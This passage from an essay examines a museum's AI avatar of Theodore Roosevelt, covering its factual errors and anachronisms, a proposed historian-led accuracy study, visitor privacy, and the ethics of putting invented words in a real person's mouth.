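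An early version was stricter and ended the session when it found the word "kill", even in "killer view", which explains the team's caution about blocking. The three checks are mainly for manipulation and improper content, so a polite, well-phrased falsehood about Roosevelt's life would pass all of them.

The exhibit could also check each sentence against the retrieved letters while the persona says the one before it. A 15-word sentence takes about six seconds to say, which leaves time to check the next one and drop it if it fails. The first sentence would go unchecked unless it came from the prepared openings. Some answers would end abruptly, but in a museum that is a smaller fault than having the president persona say something false.

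### What historians and reporters heard

Matt Oyos, a historian who has written a book on Roosevelt and the American military, tested the avatar before the opening. Radford University, where Oyos teaches, reports that the avatar did well on hard questions, including one about Roosevelt's mishandling of the Brownsville Affair of 1906. But it denied that Roosevelt had ever met Winston Churchill, though the two had dined together around the turn of the century.

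The North Dakota News Cooperative's *Roosevelt AI avatar ready for your questions* reports another doubtful answer. Asked for the three best presidents, the avatar chose Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln. But in *Theodore Roosevelt to Henry B. Adams, venting his distaste for Jefferson* (1882), Roosevelt called Jefferson his "pet aversion" and a man "of enormously overrated abilities". In 1907, during his second term, he still had a low opinion of Jefferson's presidency, according to the catalogue entry for *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to William H. Moody*. The avatar's choices are the three presidents who appear with Roosevelt on Mount Rushmore. Carving began there after he died, so the model may have been repeating a modern association from its training.

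Even the answer about tigers is partly wrong. The avatar told the girl that tigers are native to Asia and that Roosevelt "never made it there", but he visited Jerusalem and Damascus with his parents as a boy.

Michael Bakalars of Microsoft told the News Cooperative that around 50 historians can review the avatar's responses and try to confirm them. This could catch many errors after visitors have heard them. Nobody has published how many replies the historians checked or how many they found wrong, and the three mistakes that happened to reach the press cannot be used to estimate the error rate.

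### A study that would measure its accuracy

Wang and colleagues say they don't know how faithful the avatar is to the record or how often it commits anachronisms. They say that finding out would require people to compare replies systematically with their sources. The exhibit already logs most of what such a study needs, including transcripts, the model's inputs and outputs, and details of each search. The library keeps these logs for up to 30 days.

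A researcher could draw 400 completed answers at random. If 10% of them contained an unsupported claim, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. If none contained an anachronism, the true rate would probably be below 0.75%, so nearly four in every 500 answers could still contain one. A separate set of 200 answers could cover modern topics, contested history and people Roosevelt knew. Errors are most likely on these subjects, so the researcher should leave these results out of the overall rate.

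Two historians would split each answer into claims and label them independently, and a third would settle disagreements.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A particular document says it | He appealed to the people over politicians' heads |
| Inferred | It follows from the documents, but he never said it | He would have used social media to reach the public |
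| Invented | No document supports it | A citizen with a just cause can rouse the country |
| Contradicted | The record says otherwise | He never met Churchill |

Opinions need labels too, because "Roosevelt admired Jefferson" is a claim about history. For each inferred opinion, the historians should also look for documents that suggest the opposite, since the social media reply shows how much depends on the choice of story.

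Anachronism needs its own yes-or-no label, and some cases will be subtle. Novak (2026) reports in *President Trump Chats With AI Teddy Roosevelt About the Panama Canal* that Trump said he had asked the avatar how it felt about Democrats giving the canal away. Panama took full control in 1999. In an incomplete video, the avatar says it meant the canal to serve Americans, "not slip away through inaction or endless talk". If this was the answer to Trump's question, the avatar was commenting on something that happened decades after Roosevelt's death, but its words contain nothing modern. The historians would need to see the question as well as the reply to recognize the anachronism.

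Reviewers should compare each claim first with the passages the model received and then with the wider record. A claim that only the wider record supports probably came from the model's memory. The logs would also show whether the model had issued a search request and whether a curator had reviewed the records the search found. For the Churchill error, the logs could show whether the search failed or never took place.

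To measure what the archive contributes, the researcher would put the same questions to a version with the same model and persona prompt but no documents or stories. Wang and colleagues mention two simpler alternatives to their method, free role-play like this and retrieval without the analogies, and a full study would test all three. The comparison should use only the first question of each visit, because later questions respond to what the avatar has just said. The historians should not know which version wrote which answer. The version without documents might still do well, because Roosevelt is so famous. Adding two plain-voiced versions, one with the archive and one without, would supply the missing comparison of persona and grounding.

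Research on individual transcripts would need an ethics review or a formal exemption, and the researcher should remove names first. Wang and colleagues say the exhibit doesn't use its electronic tags to identify visitors. But Novak reports that a visitor's bracelet gives the display their name and age, and the avatar addressed the girl who asked about tigers as Ella.

### New words for a real person

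The main argument for Talk to TR is that it serves visitors who would never search an archive. They may not know what to look for, but they can ask a question of someone in front of them. Lina Colucci, who runs LemonSlice, which animates the avatar, told Novak that children ask about Roosevelt's favourite food and colour, and that only AI lets people today ask him something personal. Museums with recorded witnesses can replay their answers, but nobody filmed Roosevelt answering thousands of questions. A generated reply may be the only way to give his view on a subject no curator anticipated.

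The objection is that the persona's answer isn't Roosevelt's view. LemonSlice (2026) advertised that visitors would hear answers "in his own words", but Wang and colleagues concede that even a reply grounded in the archive is something Roosevelt never said. On its page about Wang and colleagues' work, the library warns other institutions that the risk to take seriously is "putting words in a real person's mouth", which it describes as unresolved. The exhibit has notices informing visitors that an AI generates the replies, but they don't show which phrases come from a letter.

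Historians have raised the same problem with the Founders Museum, a White House exhibit of 40 AI-generated videos. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association said it isn't always clear which words the figures really said or wrote and which a scriptwriter made up. Those videos at least have a fixed script that a historian can read in advance.

People can also put invented words to political use. The avatar declines to discuss living presidents, but it told Trump that a president who remembers "the nation comes first" will get through, and added, "I know you know that feeling yourself." Trump called the words fantastic. The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Gets Roasted by a Hologram in Pep Talk Gone Wrong* treated the same conversation as an unintended rebuke. Trump and the Daily Beast were both interpreting a language model's output, which carried Roosevelt's reputation.

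Private feelings are more delicate. Roosevelt went to Dakota after his wife and mother died on the same day in 1884. In Prairie Public's *Presidential library won't shy away from ugly history* (2026), Matt Briney, the library's communications chief, says Roosevelt marked the day in his journal with an X and a line about the light going out of his life. The avatar told the reporter that open skies and cold wind "worked the sorrow out of my bones". This is a plausible account of his recovery, but it describes his grief more fluently than the brief journal entry does.

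The library faces a dilemma over how its avatar should handle Roosevelt's racism. Robbie Lauf, the library's executive director, said in *President Trump talks to AI President Teddy Roosevelt* (Dura and Binkley, 2026) that visitors will learn about Roosevelt's "horrific comments" about Native Americans. If the avatar avoids the subject to remain suitable for children, it will make Roosevelt seem kinder than he does in the archive, but if it discusses the subject in character, it will invent new racist remarks for him. The library could avoid both problems by having a narrator take over from the avatar and read what Roosevelt actually wrote, with the date and source.

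Quotation would help with ordinary answers too. The exhibit already captions the avatar's speech, and the captions could show Roosevelt's recorded words in a different colour from the model's. Speech written by the model is easiest to justify when it retells a documented event, such as a hunt or a battle, and a visitor can look up the source. It is much harder to justify when the avatar speaks about Roosevelt's grief or advises a sitting president, because all a visitor gains over a quotation is the impression that Roosevelt said those words.
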